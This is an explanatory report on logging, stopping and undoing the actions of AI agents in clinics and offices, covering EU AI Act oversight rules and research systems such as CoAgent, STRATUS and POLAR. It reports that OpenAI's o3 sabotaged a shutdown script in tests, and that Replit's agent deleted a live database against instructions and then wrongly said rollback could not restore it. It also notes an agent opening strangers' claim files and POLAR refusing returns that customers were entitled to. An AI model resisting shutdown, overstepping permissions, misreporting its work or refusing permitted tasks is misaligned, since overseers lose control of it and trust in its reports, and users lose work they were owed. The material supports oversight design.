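*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the apixaban case, for example, a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls would show that the agent misread the letter, but not that the physician saw only a one-line summary. But recording how long a physician spends on each request is also a way to monitor staff, so the clinic would have to decide who may see those figures and whether they can affect appraisals.

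Six months may be too short for the benefits office. If it reviews each claim once a year, it may discover a wrong decision after the log is gone. The office must choose a retention period that suits the purpose, which arguably means more than a year, though data protection law may limit how long it can keep personal details. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

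### Five ways to interrupt an agent

Interruption can mean anything from a short pause to shutting the agent out of every system.

| Form | What happens | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The framework holds new tool calls and keeps the agent's place in the task | Requests already on their way may still take effect |
| Cancel | The framework ends the task and discards the remaining steps | Completed changes stay in the record |
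| Revoke credentials | The record server refuses the agent's requests | An existing access token may work until it expires |
| Rate limit | The server accepts only a set number of changes per minute | The agent continues, only more slowly |
| Automatic halt | Software pauses the agent when it crosses a threshold | Errors below the threshold continue |

A pause is useful when the nurse is unsure, because she or he can read the log and then let the agent continue. Revoking credentials works even if the agent's framework has failed, because the server rejects the agent's requests. But many servers accept temporary digital passes called access tokens. If a token lasts an hour and the server doesn't check whether the clinic has revoked it, the agent can keep writing for up to an hour.

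All of these controls should work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. In 7 of 100 test runs by the nonprofit Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial and o3 is now an old model, but a clinic can easily avoid the problem by putting the stop control in the framework or the record server, where the agent can't edit it.

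IMDA's examples of thresholds include an attempt at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set time. IMDA also suggests using statistical methods to detect unusual behaviour, and agents to monitor other agents. Ant International, a payments company cited in IMDA's guidance, ends a workflow after a fixed number of failed checks. A threshold could also have limited the damage when the clinic's agent guessed the addresses of strangers' claim files. Each request looked like an ordinary visit, but 20 in a row to numbered addresses would stand out, although the agent would already have opened some of the files by then.

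Each type of alert needs its own response. IMDA suggests that a minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a more serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it. A catastrophic failure may require terminating the agent and switching to a fallback, which at the clinic means staff booking appointments and processing renewals by hand. IMDA warns that people may lose these skills as agents take over the work. A clinic that can't function without its agent will probably hesitate to stop it.

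### The stop button and half-changed records

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The provider must supply this ability as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the benefits office shouldn't have to add a stop function after buying its agent.

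Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. For a robot arm, it may mean standing still, but stopping an agent between two steps can introduce an error into a record. Suppose the clinic's agent moves an appointment by cancelling the old slot and then booking a new one. If the nurse presses stop between the two calls, the patient has no appointment. Similarly, if the nurse stops the agent while it is replacing one blood thinner with another, the medication list may show neither drug, and the next interaction check will rely on that list.

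A database transaction can prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. It works well inside one system, but the clinic usually can't include an outside pharmacy's system in the same transaction. The agent can also do the steps in a safer order. If it books the new slot before it cancels the old one, a badly timed stop leaves the patient with two appointments instead of none.

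The clinic could also offer two kinds of stop, one that lets the agent finish its current unit of work and one that blocks its next call. The first makes sense when the agent is booking routine appointments on the wrong day. The immediate stop is better when the agent is sending wrong prescriptions, even if it leaves some records incomplete.

If a request is in transit when somebody presses stop, the server may still carry it out after the framework has stopped listening. The framework's log then shows a request with no result, and somebody has to check the server before repeating the call, or the pharmacy may receive the same order twice. The task and step numbers in the log show which jobs the agent left unfinished. The next section covers restoring those records.

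### How many records change before the stop

The damage from a repeated fault depends on the agent's speed and on how long it keeps running:

records changed = writes per second × seconds until the agent stops

Suppose a fault makes an agent write a wrong value to one record after another, and a person takes four minutes (240 seconds) to notice and press stop. The table compares four arrangements.

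| Arrangement | Calculation | Records changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 writes a second | 5 × 240 | 1,200 |
| One write every two seconds | 0.5 × 240 | 120 |
| 5 writes a second, with a token that works for 10 more minutes | 5 × 840 | 4,200 |
| 5 writes a second, with an automatic halt after 50 writes | 50 | 50 |

The slower rate cuts the damage by 90%, but it also slows legitimate work. An update to 6,000 records takes 20 minutes at five writes a second and 3 hours 20 minutes at one write every two seconds. A rate limit also helps little when nobody is watching the agent. Even at the slower rate, a fault that begins at midnight and runs until 8 a.m. changes 14,400 records.

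An automatic halt triggered by the number of writes can stop an agent when nobody is monitoring it. It will also stop a legitimate batch of 6,000 updates unless somebody raises the limit beforehand, and counting writes will not catch a single wrong prescription.

In August 2012, a faulty software update caused the American trading firm Knight Capital's system to make more than 4 million trades in the roughly 45 minutes it took staff to stop it. The firm lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from servers where it was working correctly. Knight's system followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but alerts that nobody acts on and an improvised stop could lead to similar damage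 with an agent that writes to thousands of records.

### How many deployed agents offer logs and a stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents, mainly from public information available by the end of 2025. It includes counts for both logging actions and stopping an agent.

| What the documentation shows | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
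| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented stop | 4 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices when the user reaches a rate limit | 12 |

Stop functions are therefore more common than detailed traces. The four agents with no documented stop are Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The last three are business platforms, the category in which agents most often work on company records. Eight of the 13 business platforms in the index connect to customer databases and update records. Some platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A clinic using such a platform would have to shut down its scheduling agent to stop a faulty prescribing agent, so staff might wait until they were sure of the fault.

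Some of the most autonomous agents are among the hardest to interrupt. Browser agents typically work at levels 4 and 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, and two of the five in the index, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, offer users no easy way to step in before the task ends. HubSpot Breeze asks for approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The earlier figures on how often people interrupt Claude Code come from users who could watch a session, and a background agent may have no user watching it.

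Other organisations' logs can be incomplete too. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that let a website recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Six agents present themselves as ordinary browsers. If the clinic's agent did this on an insurer's website, its visit would look like a human's in the insurer's log.

These counts come mostly from documents, and Staufer and colleagues did not test whether the controls work. The counts may therefore omit stop functions that developers never described and include some that fail when the system is busy. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field such as medicine, and some products have probably changed since December 2025.

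A trace on a user's screen also falls short of the clinic's log entry. The counts don't show whether the traces include old values, name an approver or resist tampering. Fewer than ten of the agents may have logs good enough for the clinic, though the number could be higher if some developers keep fuller logs than they advertise.

### Which agents need these controls

The AI Act bases its logging duties on what a system is used for. The benefits office's deciding agent must have a log, while the charity's filing agent need not, even if both are unsupervised. Autonomy matters under Article 14, which requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context. IMDA recommends concentrating on high-risk activities, such as database updates and financial transactions.

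Full logs cost money to store, can expose personal data and can make an important alert easy to miss. IMDA acknowledges that organisations struggle to extract useful information from the volume that agents produce. But nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. A clinic that logged only the uses it considered dangerous might have no record of the agent that opened strangers' claim files, which was only supposed to look up public rules, or of the one small edit that removed the blood thinner in the first section.

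It seems better to give every agent at least a separate identity, a short log entry for each tool call, and a stop that works from outside the model. This adds little work because the framework already handles every call. The clinic can then add stricter controls based on the action and the agent's autonomy.

| Control | What should make it stricter | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the log, and how long the clinic keeps it | A severe or hard-to-reverse action | Old and new values for medication lists, but only a link for routine reads |
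| Automatic halts and staff on call | More autonomy and speed | A halt for unattended overnight work, and a pause button for the nurse during the day |
| The threshold for a halt | Both | Five unreviewed medication changes, or 200 moved appointments |

The web page summariser from the section on autonomy levels would need its own identity, a log of the pages it opens and an off switch. It runs without supervision, but if it can open only approved public pages, nobody needs to be on call for it overnight.

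## Undoing what an agent has done to records

Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has already made. If a clinic's agent wrongly marked apixaban as stopped for 50 patients before it was halted, someone has to correct 50 medication lists. The clinic may be able to reverse the changes, or it may have to offset them with a second action. Either way, it has to do most of the preparation before the agent acts.

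### Five mechanisms

| Mechanism | Clinic action | How the clinic undoes it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database transaction | Change a medication list | The database discards the unfinished changes | Once the database commits them |
| Version history | Draft a note | A clinician restores the previous version | If the system never saved that version in full |
| Soft deletion | Delete a duplicate chart | Staff remove the "deleted" mark | When the system erases marked charts |
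| Delayed execution | Send a prescription | Staff cancel the order while it waits | When the delay ends |
| Compensation | Move an appointment | The agent rebooks the old slot | If another patient has taken the slot |

The database transactions described in the last section end with a step called a commit. If the agent is replacing apixaban with another blood thinner, other users see the old medication list until the commit, and the database can roll back to that list if a step fails. After the commit, the database can no longer roll back the change. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with a database tool for agents that committed each update before it replied, so a rollback command sent afterwards had no open transaction to act on. The clinic could hold the transaction open while the agent works out its next step, but that can take minutes, and other staff might be unable to edit the list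 in the meantime.

Version history keeps a full copy of the note at each change. A snapshot copies a whole system at one moment, so if the clinic restored last night's snapshot of its database to recover one note, it would lose everything staff had entered today.

Soft deletion marks a chart as deleted and hides it from normal use. A scheduled job erases the chart later, perhaps after 90 days, and until then staff can restore it by removing the mark. But the chart is probably hidden from automatic allergy checks too, so those checks would miss an allergy recorded only there until someone notices the chart is missing and restores it.

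Delaying an agent's action avoids the need to undo it. The clinic might hold each prescription for 30 minutes before sending it to the pharmacy. This helps only if a person or a program checks the prescription during that time. The delay suits a routine renewal better than an urgent antibiotic.

Compensation is for jobs that are too long, or involve too many systems, for one transaction. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a "saga" of small steps. Each step commits by itself and has a compensating step. If one fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose the agent moves an appointment in three steps:

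1. Book the new slot (compensation: cancel it).
2. Cancel the old slot (compensation: rebook it).
3. Book the patient's transport.

If no transport is available, the software rebooks the old slot and then cancels the new one. If another patient has taken the old slot by then, the clinic has to offer the next best time.

All of this assumes the software can detect whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures recovery separately from ordinary competence, gives the example of a payment system that processes a charge but whose reply never arrives, so the agent receives only a timeout. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) point out in *Tracking State Footprints* that a retry is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a dose to 5 mg is idempotent, but sending a prescription is not unless each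 order carries a unique number that lets the pharmacy recognise a repeat.

### How agent systems build in an undo

Deleting a record destroys the information needed to restore it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each tool that changes something into three segments. "Prepare" saves whatever the undo will need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" is a script that restores the earlier state. If a command deletes a database, "prepare" first copies the database's structure and contents.

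CoAgent uses these scripts to stop agents that share records from interfering with each other. It ranks the agents at the start, and if their writes to one record arrive out of that order, it reverses the misplaced writes and reapplies them in the right order. Some actions, such as sending mail or making payments, can't be reversed. Lyu and colleagues tag the tools that perform them as unrecoverable, and CoAgent holds calls to those tools until every agent ranked ahead of the caller has finished.

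Lyu and colleagues tested this by creating ten pairs of conflicting office and cloud-computing tasks and running each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent came within 5% of the accuracy of running the tasks one after another, and was 1.4 times as fast. In a second test, on 71 cloud tasks, it built 12 tools that make changes and found a working way to undo the changes each one makes. Its agents completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an unrestricted command line, but Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the guidance that a ready-made list of tools provides.

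CoAgent deletes the information needed to undo an agent's changes once the agent's session commits, so it can undo changes to resolve a conflict between two agents but not to correct a mistake that a pharmacist finds two weeks later.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses undo to let an agent try out repairs on failing cloud services. STRATUS first records the system's state and a severity score, which combines alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. It then runs up to 20 commands. If the score has not worsened, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an "undo agent" reverses the commands, latest first. In one example, a repair with a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. STRATUS refuses actions it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

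On two benchmarks, STRATUS had a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute its results on complex problems to undoing and retrying. Evidence from live services is weaker for this kind of agent. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that every production report came from the operator that had built the agent.

The method would be hard to use in a clinic because it needs a quick, automatic sign that something went wrong. A cloud service can raise an alarm within minutes of a bad change, but a wrong medication list may look normal for weeks.

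*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to teams of agents. If a flight booking fails, the system cancels the associated hotel and train. It uses a graph of the dependencies between steps to determine which ones to compensate for. Chang and Geng report that the system planned more consistently than language models alone on problems such as coordinating guests' travel to a wedding. These planning results don't show that a real hotel would accept the cancellation.

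*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether an agent's action can be undone before allowing it. A person first lists which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. Before each change, the software searches the list for a way to undo it, scores each step from 0 to 1, and gives the whole path the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks any action that scores below 0.8. Suppose a clinic were 95% confident that rebooking the old slot compensates for moving an appointment, and put the remaining loss at 20%. The score would be 0.95 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.76, so the agent could not move the appointment.

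Tests of POLAR simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models and 150 runs for each combination of model and company. The average task-completion score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. At the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models. At the shop, it fell for five of the six, possibly because POLAR refused returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request.

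POLAR's gains may not come from its search for an undo. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues let POLAR count only an exact inverse as an undo, and none of the airline's tools has one. POLAR then refused almost every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. POLAR also never runs the undo it finds, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

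The four systems would probably treat a prescription from the clinic's agent very differently.

| System | What it would do with the prescription |
|---|---|
| CoAgent | Hold it until the agents ranked ahead finish, then send it |
| STRATUS | Refuse it, because it has no exact undo |
| SagaLLM | Send it, and cancel the order if a later step fails |
| POLAR | Refuse it |

Only CoAgent and SagaLLM would let the agent do its job, and nothing in their undo mechanisms would catch a wrong dose.

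### When restoring the old record does harm

Suppose the agent wrongly removes a drug from a patient's record on Monday, and a nurse adds a penicillin allergy on Tuesday. If the clinic restores Monday morning's copy on Wednesday, it gets the drug entry back but also loses the record of the allergy.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with four small text files and three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The simplest method restored the whole file to its state before the edit. A more cautious method did so only if nobody had edited the file since the agent. The third, a three-way merge, compared the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it, and now to identify the agent's changes. The results were the same for all four files.

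| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| A later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

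A fourth scenario had no saved copy to restore from, so the software withheld the agent's edit.

They also tested six tools for Git, which programmers use to keep versions of code, and SQLite, a small database system. The tests covered 16 scenarios, each with two sets of data. In one Git scenario, a colleague saved a change after the agent had saved its own. The command meant to undo the agent's change left it in place and instead removed the colleague's change from the project's history, although the colleague's file survived on disk. In another scenario, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

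In SQLite, undoing the creation of a table meant deleting it. When a colleague had added a row in the meantime, the undo deleted that row too. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have passed. A proper test must also check that later work is still there.

A conditional undo worked better. At the clinic, the command might be "change the dose back to 5 mg if it is still the 10 mg that the agent wrote". In SQLite, this kind of command restored the old value without affecting a colleague's edit to another row. It did nothing if someone had changed the same row after the agent did.

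The experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe particular claims, used invented data and did not test edits made at the same moment as the undo.

Undoing an agent's edit to a medical record can be dangerous even when the software finds no conflict with later edits. Suppose the agent removes the blood thinner apixaban from a medication list by mistake, and a physician who sees no blood thinner listed adds another, rivaroxaban. Because the two edits are on separate lines, a three-way merge would restore apixaban and keep rivaroxaban, and if anyone acted on that list, the patient could take both drugs at once. Software can detect that a record has changed since the agent's edit, but a clinician has to decide whether the later change depended on the error.

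### Effects outside the record

Restoring a record does not undo what people did while it was wrong. It does not reverse a disclosure, return tablets that a patient has already collected, or recover money that someone has spent. If an agent at a benefits office overpays a claimant by €900 and she spends it on rent, reversing the payment leaves her with a debt she did not choose.

Decisions are harder to trace than payments. In the example of the missing blood thinner, the clinic would need to find everything based on the wrong list, including the painkiller order, letters to specialists and copies that other agents made.

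Mraz and colleagues propose recording each task's "footprint", meaning everything it read and wrote, mainly to prevent conflicts between agents. This record would also help with repairs. The clinic could search for every task that read version 13 of the medication list and have a pharmacist review the results. The footprint should include the agent's own memory. If the agent has stored "this patient no longer takes apixaban" for future sessions, it may repeat the error after the clinic has corrected the chart.

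### Amending a record instead of erasing the error

Corrections to medical and financial records usually keep the wrong entry readable, because other people may have relied on it and a later reader may need to know what it said. This differs from many software systems, where a good undo leaves no trace.

American health privacy rules let patients ask a provider to amend their records. If the provider agrees, it must identify the affected entries and attach the amendment or link to it. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform anyone it knows has the wrong information and could rely on it to the patient's detriment. The Food and Drug Administration requires an audit trail for electronic records that drug and device companies keep under its rules, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. Germany's Commercial Code similarly forbids changing a bookkeeping entry in a way that makes its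 original content impossible to determine.

Bookkeepers usually correct an error in accounts by adding new entries. If an agent recorded a €600 invoice as €900, the bookkeeper adds an entry of −€900 and another of €600. The balance is then right, and an auditor can still see all three entries.

The clinic's agent should correct the medication list by adding a version that names the error and who corrected it, because restoring a backup over the current record would remove the evidence that a physician once saw a list without apixaban. An entry in the wrong patient's chart needs more care, because leaving it visible exposes someone else's details. The FHIR standard for health data has an "entered in error" status for such cases, and a chart system can hide entries with this status from everyday use while keeping them for auditors.

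### The Replit deletion

An incident in July 2025 shows why an organisation should not rely on an agent's account of what it can undo. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Lemkin, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies.

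The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database, but he tried it and reported that it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company's backups allowed a one-click restore of a whole project. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on new code could not reach customers' records.

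The public accounts come from Lemkin and Masad and don't show whether the restored database was missing anything written after the backup. The recovery depended on a backup that the agent did not control. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given up on them.

### How much research covers recovery

Few studies of agents deal with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, along with related research. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27, about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions that the stored information had affected. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the information became corrupted, or what resources it required.

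The review surveys research rather than products, and much of it concerns agents' memories, not customer or patient records. A hospital's chart system may have good version history that no paper on agents mentions. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the low count is probably not just an oversight.

### Does a reliable undo justify fewer approvals?

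The case for fewer approvals is that an undo can repair errors a reviewer would have missed. In the simulation described in the section on human approval, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts. If reviewers at the clinic did no better, about 67% of the expected harm would remain.

An undo may work better or worse than that, depending on how often someone notices the error in time. Suppose the clinic can undo 90% of the harm from each error noticed in time. Patients might catch 80% of wrong appointments because they get a text message, while staff might catch only 20% of wrong medication lists. Apart from the two-thirds, these figures are invented.

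| Share of harm that remains | Move an appointment | Change a medication list |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 67% | 67% |
| Undo only | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% | 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82% |
| Both | 0.67 × 0.28 = 19% | 0.67 × 0.82 = 55% |

With these numbers, undo works better than approval once people notice more than about 37% of errors in time. The clinic could let the agent move routine appointments without approval and spend the reviewers' time on medication lists. The figures for using both are probably optimistic, because an error that a reviewer misses may also be harder for others to notice.

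The case against relying on undo is that few organisations know whether their undo works. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command does not by itself justify autonomy. Besides their three conditions for exact restoration, they would require a tested undo method and protection for later work. Prescriptions fail the condition that nobody outside has acted on the change, however good the clinic's backups are, and medication lists often fail it too.

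The two positions are compatible if the clinic has to prove that an undo works before it stops requiring approval. In a drill, it could plant errors in a copy of its records, have staff make normal edits afterwards and then ask someone to repair the damage. The clinic would measure how long people took to notice the errors, how long the repair took and whether the later edits survived. If the undo for appointments passed, the agent could move appointments without approval until the next drill, or until the chart system changed.
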